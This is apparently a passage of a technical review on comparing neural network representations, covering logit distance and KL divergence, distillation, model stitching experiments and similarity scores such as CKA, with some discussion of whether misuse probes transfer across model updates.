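With τ = 0.00001, log τ is -11.5 and the multiplier is 4 × 132.5 × 100,000, or about 53 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance of at most 1, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.00000002. The better of the two compressed Llama models that Thrash and colleagues made had a divergence of 0.40 from the original. Even if none of its probabilities fell below 0.00001, the bound would allow a squared logit distance of up to 21 million.

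A larger vocabulary makes this worse. GPT-2's probabilities add up to 1 over about 50,000 tokens, so the smallest can't exceed 0.00002, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million. Real language models give most tokens probabilities far lower than 0.00002.

A better proof could lower the multiplier, but not by enough. Suppose two models choose between two labels, and the first gives the rare label a probability of 0.00002 while the second gives it 0.00001. Their KL divergence is about 0.0000039 and their squared logit distance is about 0.24. The ratio is about 62,000, so no valid multiplier for τ = 0.00001 can be smaller than that. Replacing KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, doesn't help because it also gives little weight to rare labels.

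### What distilled students keep

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, so it is a natural test of whether nearly equal outputs imply similar representations. The usual method minimizes the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two methods that match logits, one by minimizing absolute differences and the other by minimizing squared differences. They trained five teachers on each dataset and used each method to train five students per teacher.

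On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the last layer had 50 entries. On SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in 33 classes, it had 10. Each SUB image also has one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest color, and the teacher learned to predict both the class and the attribute. The students were trained only on the teacher's class outputs. "Concept accuracy" in the table is the accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute, refitted on each model's last layer.

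| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 mean canonical correlation with teacher | SUB class accuracy | SUB concept accuracy | SUB mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 54.0% | – | 91% | 92% | – |
| KL student | 48.0% | 0.515 | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student with absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 0.767 | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student with squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.763 | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

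The KL students classified the birds slightly better than their teachers, but a linear probe could barely recover the birds' attributes from the students' representations. Guessing would be right 3 percent of the time. Ranking the models by class accuracy alone would have put these students above their teachers, despite the loss of nearly all linearly readable attribute information.

The theorem explains why the logit students could learn about the attributes. Because the teacher has 33 classes and only ten entries in its last layer, its logits determine the last-layer vector up to a linear map. The logits therefore contained all the information about crest color that was in the last layer, and some of it was in the logits of species to which the teacher assigned very low probability. A student that copies all the logits has to copy that information too, whereas a KL student can reach a low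 loss without it.

The logit students lost 17 to 20 percentage points of concept accuracy despite a mean canonical correlation of 0.99. Almost perfect average similarity can therefore hide a loss that lowers the accuracy of a 33-class probe.

On SUB, the KL students ended up further from their teachers than the logit students did in KL divergence as well as logit distance, so part of their failure may come from how training went rather than from the measure itself. A cleaner test would compare students with equal KL divergence from the teacher but different logit distances. The pentagon shows that such pairs exist, but not how often distillation produces them.

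These results are probably compatible with the finding that frozen probes for harmful requests kept working on distilled language models. Those models were successors of the base models on which the probes were trained, whereas each SUB student was a separate training run with its own random seed. Starting from the same weights probably preserves much that matching outputs alone does not. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested logit distillation on language models.

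### Which measure fits two language models

The right measure depends on the conclusion being drawn. KL divergence is a sensible choice for showing that users will see the same text. At r = 20, each pentagon model gives the correct label in about 499,999 of every 500,000 sampled answers. Differences in the remaining answers would rarely matter to a user.

Logit distance is the better measure for claiming that a refitted probe will still work, but its raw value means little without a scale. If two models with 50,000-token vocabularies differ by 0.1 in every centered logit, their squared logit distance is 50,000 × 0.01 = 500, even though a difference of 0.1 is tiny if the logits vary by several units. The pentagon models at r = 10 also have a squared distance of 500, but that is twice the total variance of their logits (250), which is what we'd expect from completely unrelated logits. Dividing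 the squared distance by the total variance would make values from different models easier to compare.

Logit distance has a drawback for large vocabularies. Most tokens are implausible in any given context, and their logits may be partly noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that training a student model to match these logits could teach it meaningless behavior. A large logit distance between two language models might likewise come mainly from tokens that neither would ever produce.

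One possible compromise is to compute the KL divergence at a higher temperature, dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax. This raises the probabilities of unlikely tokens. For the pentagon models at r = 20, a temperature of 10 raises the divergence from 0.000045 to 0.64, which makes their disagreement obvious. The most likely tokens still have the most weight, which limits the influence of noise. I don't know of a guarantee for representations that uses this measure at a moderate temperature.

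*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) provides some evidence on logit distance in real language models. It compared 26 pairs of models on 100 documents. The models in each pair shared a tokenizer, so their logits referred to the same tokens. Most pairs came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Within each family, pairs with closer logits also agreed more on which input tokens most influenced the output and which received the most attention.

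This supports logit distance as a useful measure, but it doesn't show that the hidden vectors are alike. An input token's influence on the logits is a property of the function, so two models with the same function must agree on it however they represent the text. Attention is internal, but the models agreed on its total over all heads and differed much more in how they divided it among heads. Across 67 models, the correlation between a model's totals and the consensus of the other models was 0.87 on the same document. For the division among heads, the correlation was only 0.37 between models of different architectures.

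Maiorca and colleagues also prove that similar logits imply similar influence if the models are smooth enough and influence fades with distance in the text. But the models' logits must stay close after any small change to any input token's vector. Most of the changed vectors don't correspond to real tokens, so tests on ordinary text can't check this condition.

A developer with both versions of an updated model can compute the logit distance between them on ordinary text. An outsider who sees only sampled text can't, because a token with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear. A small distance is evidence of similarity only in the last layer, and only on inputs like those tested. Google's misuse probes read a middle layer of Gemini, so Google has to test them on the new activations to learn whether they still work after an update.

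## What successful model stitching shows

Logit distance compares two networks' outputs. Model stitching tests their activations more directly, by feeding one network's activations into the other and checking whether the combination still works. For image classifiers, a working combination is much weaker evidence that the two networks represent their inputs alike than many researchers have taken it to be.

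### The procedure

Suppose networks A and B both classify images. A stitching experiment usually goes like this:

1. Train both networks, then freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both at some layer, and keep the front part of A (the sender) and the back part of B (the receiver).
3. Join the two parts with a simple map, usually an affine one, which turns A's activation vector h into Sh + b.
4. Train only S and b, normally on the labels of the original task.
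5. Compare the combined network's test accuracy with B's. The drop is the stitching penalty.

Convolutional image networks keep one activation vector for each position in the image, and the map applies the same S and b at every position.

The map has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Researchers check for this by repeating the experiment with an untrained sender with random weights. If that combination also scores well, the map accounts for the score, rather than what the sender learned.

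A stitch undoes many of the changes described in earlier sections. If A's vectors are a rotated or rescaled copy of B's, S can apply the inverse, and if A has extra neurons that don't affect its output, S can ignore them. A low penalty therefore doesn't show whether a frozen probe would work on both networks, and at best suggests that a refitted one would.

### Why good stitches looked like shared representations

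Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). The receiving network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers and an error rate of 43 percent on ImageNet. Plugging in another network's front without a trained map raised the error above 99 percent. With a trained map, a front from another network trained on ImageNet gave an error of 43 percent when cut after the first layer and 50 percent when cut after the fifth. A front trained on photographs of places also matched AlexNet when cut after the first layer, but its error reached 65 percent after the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and interchangeable, while later ones are more specific to the task.

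In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found broader evidence for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which networks share representations, over the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every network is different inside. Stitching CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random weights added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. Stitching ImageNet networks added up to about 5 points when one had learned its features from labels and the other from unlabeled images. Untrained front layers did much worse, especially when the stitch was at a late layer. Front layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000.

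Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the Anna Karenina scenario. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that large vision models trained with different data and objectives can also be stitched reliably if the map between them is trained suitably.

### Accurate stitches with unfamiliar activations

Later experiments showed that the receiver can perform well on activations quite unlike its own. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched a trained network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing. They then trained the map to keep accuracy high while lowering the CKA similarity between the original and mapped activations. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. Ordinary stitches between separately trained networks of a similar type had an average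 CKA of about 0.92.

This was a deliberate construction, like the elephants of Braun and colleagues, but CKA also fell in ordinary stitching. Csiszárik and colleagues started with the linear map that best matched the receiver's own activations, then trained it on the task. Performance rose while CKA fell, so training for accuracy can evidently move the activations away from the ones the receiver normally gets.

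Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched layers that don't correspond. They trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with over 90 percent accuracy, and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of blocks. Each sender layer fitted nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to fit only one or two nearby layers. Activations from near the end of one network could therefore replace those near the start of another. Stitches from early layers to late ones usually failed.

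One possible explanation is that late layers keep much more detail about the image than researchers had assumed. Another is that the map gives the receiver unfamiliar activations that happen to produce the right label. Hernandez and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the expected ones, but the result was inconclusive.

### Stitching color, birdsong and noise

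Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks known to use different information. They made versions of the MNIST digits with colored backgrounds, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the color. They then trained the stitching map on images where each digit always had its own background color. Stitching the color network into the digit network worked at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

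The color network might still have passed along some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of color and stitched it into a network trained on grayscale digits, which classified digits with 99.0 percent accuracy. They trained and tested the map using only the patches, which contained no digits. The stitched network labeled the colors with 100 percent accuracy at every layer.

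Another experiment replaced the sender with noise. Each of the ten classes had a random vector as its center, and adding random noise to that vector produced 6,000 examples per class. These vectors also stitched successfully into a digit network.

The experiments with larger networks used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One network was trained on birdsong spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and another on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose altered textures force a network to rely on shape.

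| Sender | Receiver | Cut before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before last layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized | ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

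The combinations were tested on the sender's kind of data, so in most rows the last column is a reference point from a different task. By the usual standard, noise would count as a better representation of ImageNet than the one the ImageNet network learned.

### How an affine map can relocate clusters

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations already form well-separated clusters, one per class. A small example shows why that can be enough. Suppose the sender's three clusters are centered at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the receiver's centers for the same classes are (5, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 7). Setting b = (5, 1) sends the first center to its target. The first column of S must then be (2, 2) - (5, 1) = (-3, 1), and the second must be (4, 7) - (5, 1) = (-1, 6). This map sends all three centers to their targets, and we could have chosen any other three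 targets.

The same works for ten clusters if the nine differences between one center and the others are linearly independent. We choose b to place the first center, and S can then send the nine differences anywhere. If the centers are random vectors with hundreds of entries, the differences are almost certain to be linearly independent. So a map can put ten clusters of noise where the receiver's representations of the ten digits normally lie, and the receiver will label them correctly.

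The scatter within each cluster also affects stitching accuracy. In the example, a point offset from its cluster's center by (0.1, 0) lands (-0.3, 0.1) away from the target, which is harmless if the receiver's classes are far enough apart. When Smith and colleagues added more noise around each center, stitching accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

Another experiment stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network reached the original accuracy at several layers, especially the later ones. The stitching map can therefore do more than find matching content, since it made the network treat its own 7s as 8s.

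The control with a random sender doesn't detect this problem. An untrained network doesn't sort images into classes, so it produces no clean clusters for the map to move. The control rules out the possibility that the map learns the task itself, but not that it only relabels the sender's answers.

Stitching just before the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed. Let W_A and W_B be the last weight matrices of the sender and receiver, and suppose that the rows of W_B are linearly independent. Then there is a map S with W_B S = W_A, so W_B Sh = W_A h, and the combined network computes exactly the sender's logits (b can account for any added constants). Even an elephant network would stitch perfectly into an ordinary one at this point. Success here therefore shows only that the sender's last layer can classify the images, which we already knew.

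A stitch may also perform poorly just because its map was badly trained. The Stylized network alone classifies 56.2 percent of its own test images correctly, so some map placed before the last layer should match that accuracy when passing its activations to the ImageNet network. The trained map reached only 49.2 percent.

The cluster argument is exact only when each image has a single activation vector. In convolutional layers, the same matrix has to work at every position, which may be part of why noise failed at the earliest cuts. Clusters also don't explain why Bansal and colleagues could stitch the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects to the second half of a ten-class network, since the first network had no reason to form ten clusters. The early layers of different networks may have similar features, but early cuts are also a lenient test because the receiving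 network still has most of its layers left to process its input. Cuts in the middle are probably the most informative.

### Matching activations instead of labels

A map trained on labels may score well without reproducing the receiver's usual activations. Direct matching trains the map to reproduce them, by minimizing the distance between the mapped vector Sh_A(x) + b and the vector h_B(x) that the receiver would normally compute for each input x. This method needs no labels, and the best map has a closed formula.

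*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares the two methods with simple checks. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position. The tests covered eight blocks of a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and twelve of a small vision transformer, so guessing would be right about 12 percent of the time for the first and 8 percent for the second.

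| Method | Same layer found within ResNet | Within transformer | Corresponding layer found between ResNets | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on labels, scored by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

With label training, other layers often looked more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize activations unlike the receiver's usual ones. In most cases the detectors separated stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the combined network was very accurate. This is good evidence for the second explanation that Hernandez and colleagues proposed. Direct matching mostly produced normal-looking activations when accuracy was high, and accuracy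 was low when it couldn't produce them.

Direct matching therefore gives some evidence that separately trained ResNets have similar activations at corresponding layers. The evidence for transformers is poor because direct matching scored by accuracy barely beat guessing, though neighboring blocks may be so similar that the exact one is hard to find.

### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Two networks can stitch well even if they use different cues, and direct matching doesn't prevent this. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose color indicated the class. The sender did barely better than guessing on ordinary images, but it still stitched well into a normal CIFAR-10 network at deep layers, whether they trained the map on labels, on the receiver's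 outputs, or by direct matching.

Their remedy is to train the map on inputs that the sender represents almost identically to real images. For each training image x, they create an input x′ by adjusting random noise until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for x. They then train the map so that the combined network treats x′ as the receiver alone would, and test it on real images.

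If both networks ignore the same differences between images, the receiver treats x′ much like x, and the map learns something useful. But if the sender uses only the colored pixel, x′ might share little else with x. The receiver's response to x′ then has little to do with the correct class, so a map learned from it fails on real images. In the experiment, agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance as the biased sender's layers replaced more of the receiver's. It fell less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random starting weights.

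The same test showed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Standard stitching had suggested the two kinds were alike. Pairs of resistant networks were the most similar under this test.

This standard is demanding because x′ usually looks nothing like a photograph, so two networks could be interchangeable on every natural image and still fail. The test comes closer to measuring whether two networks compute the same function than whether they behave the same on the data. It seems too strict for judging whether a probe will work on ordinary inputs, but more relevant if someone might choose inputs to fool the probe. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed true measure of similarity to check their results against.

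### Usable information and stitching in both directions

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give a more precise account of what a stitch measures. Usable information is the information that a limited kind of predictor can actually extract. Let V be a set of predictors, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any of them can reach when predicting the label Y from the activations Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest without seeing Z. The usable information is

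I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) - H_V(Y | Z).

For example, two random bits completely determine their XOR, but they contain no linearly usable information about it, because even the best-fitting logistic regression predicts it no better than guessing.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that the gap between the best stitched network's loss and the receiver's own loss equals the usable information about the label that the receiver's activations have and the sender's lack. A good stitch shows that this gap is small in only one direction, so they require good stitches in both directions before calling two representations functionally similar.

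In a comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, stitching in the two directions often gave very different results. This fits the lopsided pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found. An early layer contains all the information that a later one has, but not in a form that a linear map and a few remaining layers can use. A late layer has already sorted the images by class, so it can supply what the layers after an earlier layer need.

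Requiring stitching to work in both directions doesn't rule out a stitch that only matches cluster centers. If one affine map moves ten centers in general position to ten others in general position, another affine map can move them back. Smith and colleagues found that the digit network also stitched into the color network at some layers.

Successful stitching is stronger evidence of similarity when the task is more detailed, and the strictest task is to reconstruct the input. Almudévar and Ortega prove, under mild conditions, that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it. The reverse doesn't hold. When they tested networks on both the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and its 20 broader groups, similarity was almost always higher for the broader groups. They also found many pairs of layers with high stitching accuracy whose activations predicted each other poorly.

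### Moving probes and autoencoders between language models

Predicting the next token requires much finer distinctions than sorting images into ten classes. An affine map on 768-entry vectors, the size of the smallest GPT-2's residual stream, can send at most 769 points in general position to arbitrary targets. Text provides far more contexts than that, so a map that works on new text can't succeed just by moving a few clusters.

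Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models from the same family. They used direct matching in both directions, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the average loss for predicting the next token, where lower is better.

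| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 result is impressive because the larger model's back half, given the smaller model's activations, performed almost as well as the small model alone. The Gemma result in the same direction, from small to large, is much weaker. The stitched model's loss is 0.76 higher than the small model's, so it typically gives the correct token a little under half the probability that the small model does.

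These maps can also transfer a linear probe from one model to another. Suppose w is a linear probe for the small model, and the map from the large model to the small one is h ↦ Ph + b. Applying the probe after the map gives w·(Ph + b) = (Pᵀw)·h + w·b, which is a linear probe for the large model. This new probe needs no labeled examples from the large model, only activations from both models on the same text. On eight classification datasets, probes transferred from the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on average as probes trained directly on the larger one.

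We can transfer an SAE in a similar way by mapping the large model's activations down, applying the small model's SAE, and mapping the result back up. The three steps combine into a single SAE for the large model, with new encoder and dictionary matrices. These SAEs worked better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model, and in the Gemma pair they left as much as 42 percent of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the small model's stream has fewer entries, so a transferred SAE can only detect directions within a smaller subspace of the large stream. The transferred SAEs were still useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, they reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50 percent, even counting the computation used to train the map.

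Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, from one model to another. Some vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language worked almost as well as vectors made for the receiving model, while others had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

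The SAE features showed a similar split. Features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently in the GPT-2 pair. Features for meaning, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly. This matters for safety because a probe for requests about cyberattacks detects meaning, so it could transfer badly even if the average result is good. The models in each pair shared a tokenizer and training data, so the results may not extend to models from different developers.

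### Which view the stitches support

Stitching can't directly test whether a function determines its network up to known symmetries, because the stitched networks have similar scores but not the same function. But it does suggest that those symmetries don't explain how trained networks differ. If two ReLU networks differed only in the order and scale of their units, a map with one nonzero entry per row would be enough to stitch them. When Csiszárik and colleagues forced their maps to be sparse, direct matching lost much of its accuracy once 80 to 90 percent of the entries were zero, even though that leaves several nonzero entries per row in a layer of 64 units.

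The low-CKA stitch supports the view that identical behavior leaves representations very free, at least when behavior is measured by accuracy. If we treat the stitching map as an extra layer of the original network, the network has almost the same accuracy but different activations. The results with distant layers, color and noise also support this view, because they show how many different activations a receiver can classify correctly. None of these results shows that ordinary training produces representations that differ this much.

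The early results of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues fit the view that training leads to shared representations, but relocated clusters could also explain many of the late-layer stitches. The direct matches between ResNets are stronger evidence for that view, and the language model results are stronger still, because they cover a much finer task and include probes that work after being moved to another model. The sharing has limits, since networks trained on different cues failed the test with identically represented inputs. Whichever view of training is right, Almudévar and Ortega's theorem shows that a good stitch on a coarse task doesn't imply similar activations. A developer who moves a misuse probe to a new model should therefore test it there on labeled requests, even if the stitched model predicts text almost perfectly.

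## What similarity scores show

A similarity score is a single number computed from two networks' activations on the same inputs. Unlike stitching, it doesn't require a trained map or a task to test it on. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores, and two of them can rank the same pairs of networks in opposite orders because they are sensitive to different changes.

### Four scores and the changes they leave out

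Suppose X is a table of one network's activations at some layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and Y is the same kind of table for another network. We first subtract each column's average, so shifting a whole representation doesn't affect the scores.

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. If ρ_i is the correlation of pair i and X has p units, then

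mean canonical correlation = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_p) / p.

An invertible linear map of either representation doesn't change this score.

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. We scale both tables so that their squared entries add up to 1, then rotate X to bring it as close as possible to Y:

d² = min_R ‖Y - XR‖² = 2 - 2‖XᵀY‖_*.

Here R is any orthogonal matrix, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. d² ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2.

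CKA, which appeared earlier as a comparison of similarity matrices, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the centered similarity matrices of two representations, with each matrix treated as one long vector. Like Procrustes distance, it doesn't change if we rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale a representation.

Nearest-neighbor overlap uses only the identities of each input's closest neighbors. If N_X(i) contains the k inputs whose vectors in X are nearest to that of input i, then

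overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Even a nonlinear recoding leaves the overlap at 1 if every input keeps the same k neighbors.

Rotation changes none of the four scores, so two versions of Llama 3 8B that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream match perfectly on all of them. A probe trained on one version could still fail on the other if it isn't retrained.

### Two changes to a rectangle

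A small example shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose a network represents four inputs as (3, 1), (3, -1), (-3, 1) and (-3, -1), the corners of a rectangle. We compare it with one network that sets the second entry to zero and another that multiplies it by 4.

| Score | Second entry set to zero | Second entry multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
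| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is best) | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Setting the entry to zero destroys information that no probe can recover, while multiplying it by 4 doesn't harm a refitted probe. Only the mean canonical correlation falls more when the entry is set to zero than when it is multiplied by 4.

The scores differ in how they weight large and small directions. When we compare the rectangle with itself, the first entry contributes 81 times as much as the second to CKA's numerator and nine times as much to the Procrustes match. Both entries contribute equally to the mean canonical correlation. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give CKA's heavier weighting of large directions as a likely reason why it misses changes in small ones.

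Canonical correlation can give unrelated representations a perfect score when there are few inputs. If two networks have two units each, three inputs give each network three points in a plane, which nearly always form a triangle. An affine map can turn any triangle into any other, and canonical correlation is unaffected by such maps, so the networks will nearly always score 1 whatever they represent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that every score unaffected by invertible linear maps has this problem when a representation has more dimensions than there are inputs. They introduced CKA partly to avoid it.

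### Changing CKA without changing what the network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input's vector can reduce CKA almost to zero. Suppose two representations of n inputs are identical except that one input's vector x has moved very far away in the second. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

1/(n - 1) × ‖x‖² / (average squared length) × √D,

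where D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the data effectively fill. For 10,000 inputs, a vector x of average length and D = 25, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. CKA falls this far because the moved vector's inner product with itself eventually dwarfs every other entry of the similarity matrix.

A single vector has to move a long way to lower CKA much, but moving a whole group of inputs lowers it much sooner. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and shifted the representations of a subset of the images in a direction that doesn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to near zero, although one linear classifier could still classify both the original and the shifted representations with over 90 percent accuracy. Such a shift has no effect on a later layer if that layer's incoming weights are perpendicular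 to it.

They also trained a network to keep its original outputs while the CKA values between its layers formed a chosen picture, such as a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The altered networks were between 85.3 and 85.7 percent accurate, compared with 85.9 percent for the original. In other runs they made all the layers look alike or all look different, which lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. In a network whose layers had been made to look alike, they found that training had pushed part of one class far away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

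High similarity scores can also be misleading. The early layers of a network trained on correct labels had high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, although the networks' filters looked completely different.

These findings do not show that CKA values from ordinary training are usually wrong. Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter the problematic changes, and they recommend particular caution with models whose training history is unknown.

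### How well scores track behavior

Ding and colleagues tested whether networks that differ more in their representations also differ more in behavior. They mostly used versions of BERT, an early transformer language model. In each test, they took the best-performing network or layer as a reference. They ranked the others by their distance from it under a given score, ranked them again by their difference in performance, and compared the two rankings. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The last column is for a version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations.

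| What varied | Measure of behavior | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and random seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
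| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The scores did well when the networks differed a lot and poorly when they differed only in their random seeds. For image classifiers with different seeds, tested on corrupted images, neither Procrustes distance nor CKA reached 0.1.

The deletion test is the most relevant to probes. Ding and colleagues removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least, until each score showed a larger change than the usual difference between two random seeds. For CKA, this meant removing 97 percent of the directions, which lowered the accuracy of a sentiment probe from 80 to 63 percent (guessing gives 50). The change passed that threshold at 85 percent for Procrustes distance, with probe accuracy at 70 percent, and at 55 percent for weighted canonical correlation,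 with probe accuracy at 75 percent.

Procrustes distance was the most consistent score in these tests, but they covered only a few scores and models. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark with 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests compare the scores with differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three use groups of networks that should differ by design, for example because some were trained on random labels. The last checks whether distant layers score as less similar than neighboring ones. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, no score was consistently best at tracking differences in accuracy and outputs.

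Similarity scores also depend on the choice of inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. Scores varied most across datasets for pairs of models with intermediate CKA values. Models with similar representations performed similarly on datasets from a single domain, but this link was consistently weak on specialized datasets.

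### Whether CKA still rises with model size

These weaknesses matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which rests partly on the finding that similarity scores rise with model ability. Huh and colleagues measured this by giving image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions.

Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 204 pairs of models and corrected for two sources of inflation in the similarity scores. Models with more dimensions can have higher CKA by chance. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the highest-scoring pair.

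Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and recomputes the score many times. If τ is a value that only about 5 percent of these shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s - τ) / (1 - τ)),

where s is the original score. If the original score is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores must be maxima as well.

After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

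In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The average CKA of randomly paired representations is √(D_A D_B) / (n - 1), where D_A and D_B are the participation ratios of the two layers. With n = 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.05 if both ratios are 50 and about 0.29 if both are 300. For neighbor overlap with k = 10, the average is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for every pair of layers. So when a calibration takes the maximum over layers, the layers with the highest participation ratios can set the threshold for CKA, even if the similarity is between other layers.

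Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.05, and a large one has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.16 and 0.13, so calibration makes the score fall with model size instead of rise. Shi and colleagues found that calibration reversed the trend in one of four language model families and removed most or all of it in two others. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 image models.

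| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | -0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | -0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only three model sizes. With three sizes, a perfect ordering arises by chance one time in six. More importantly, when Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families at both the middle layer and the last layer.

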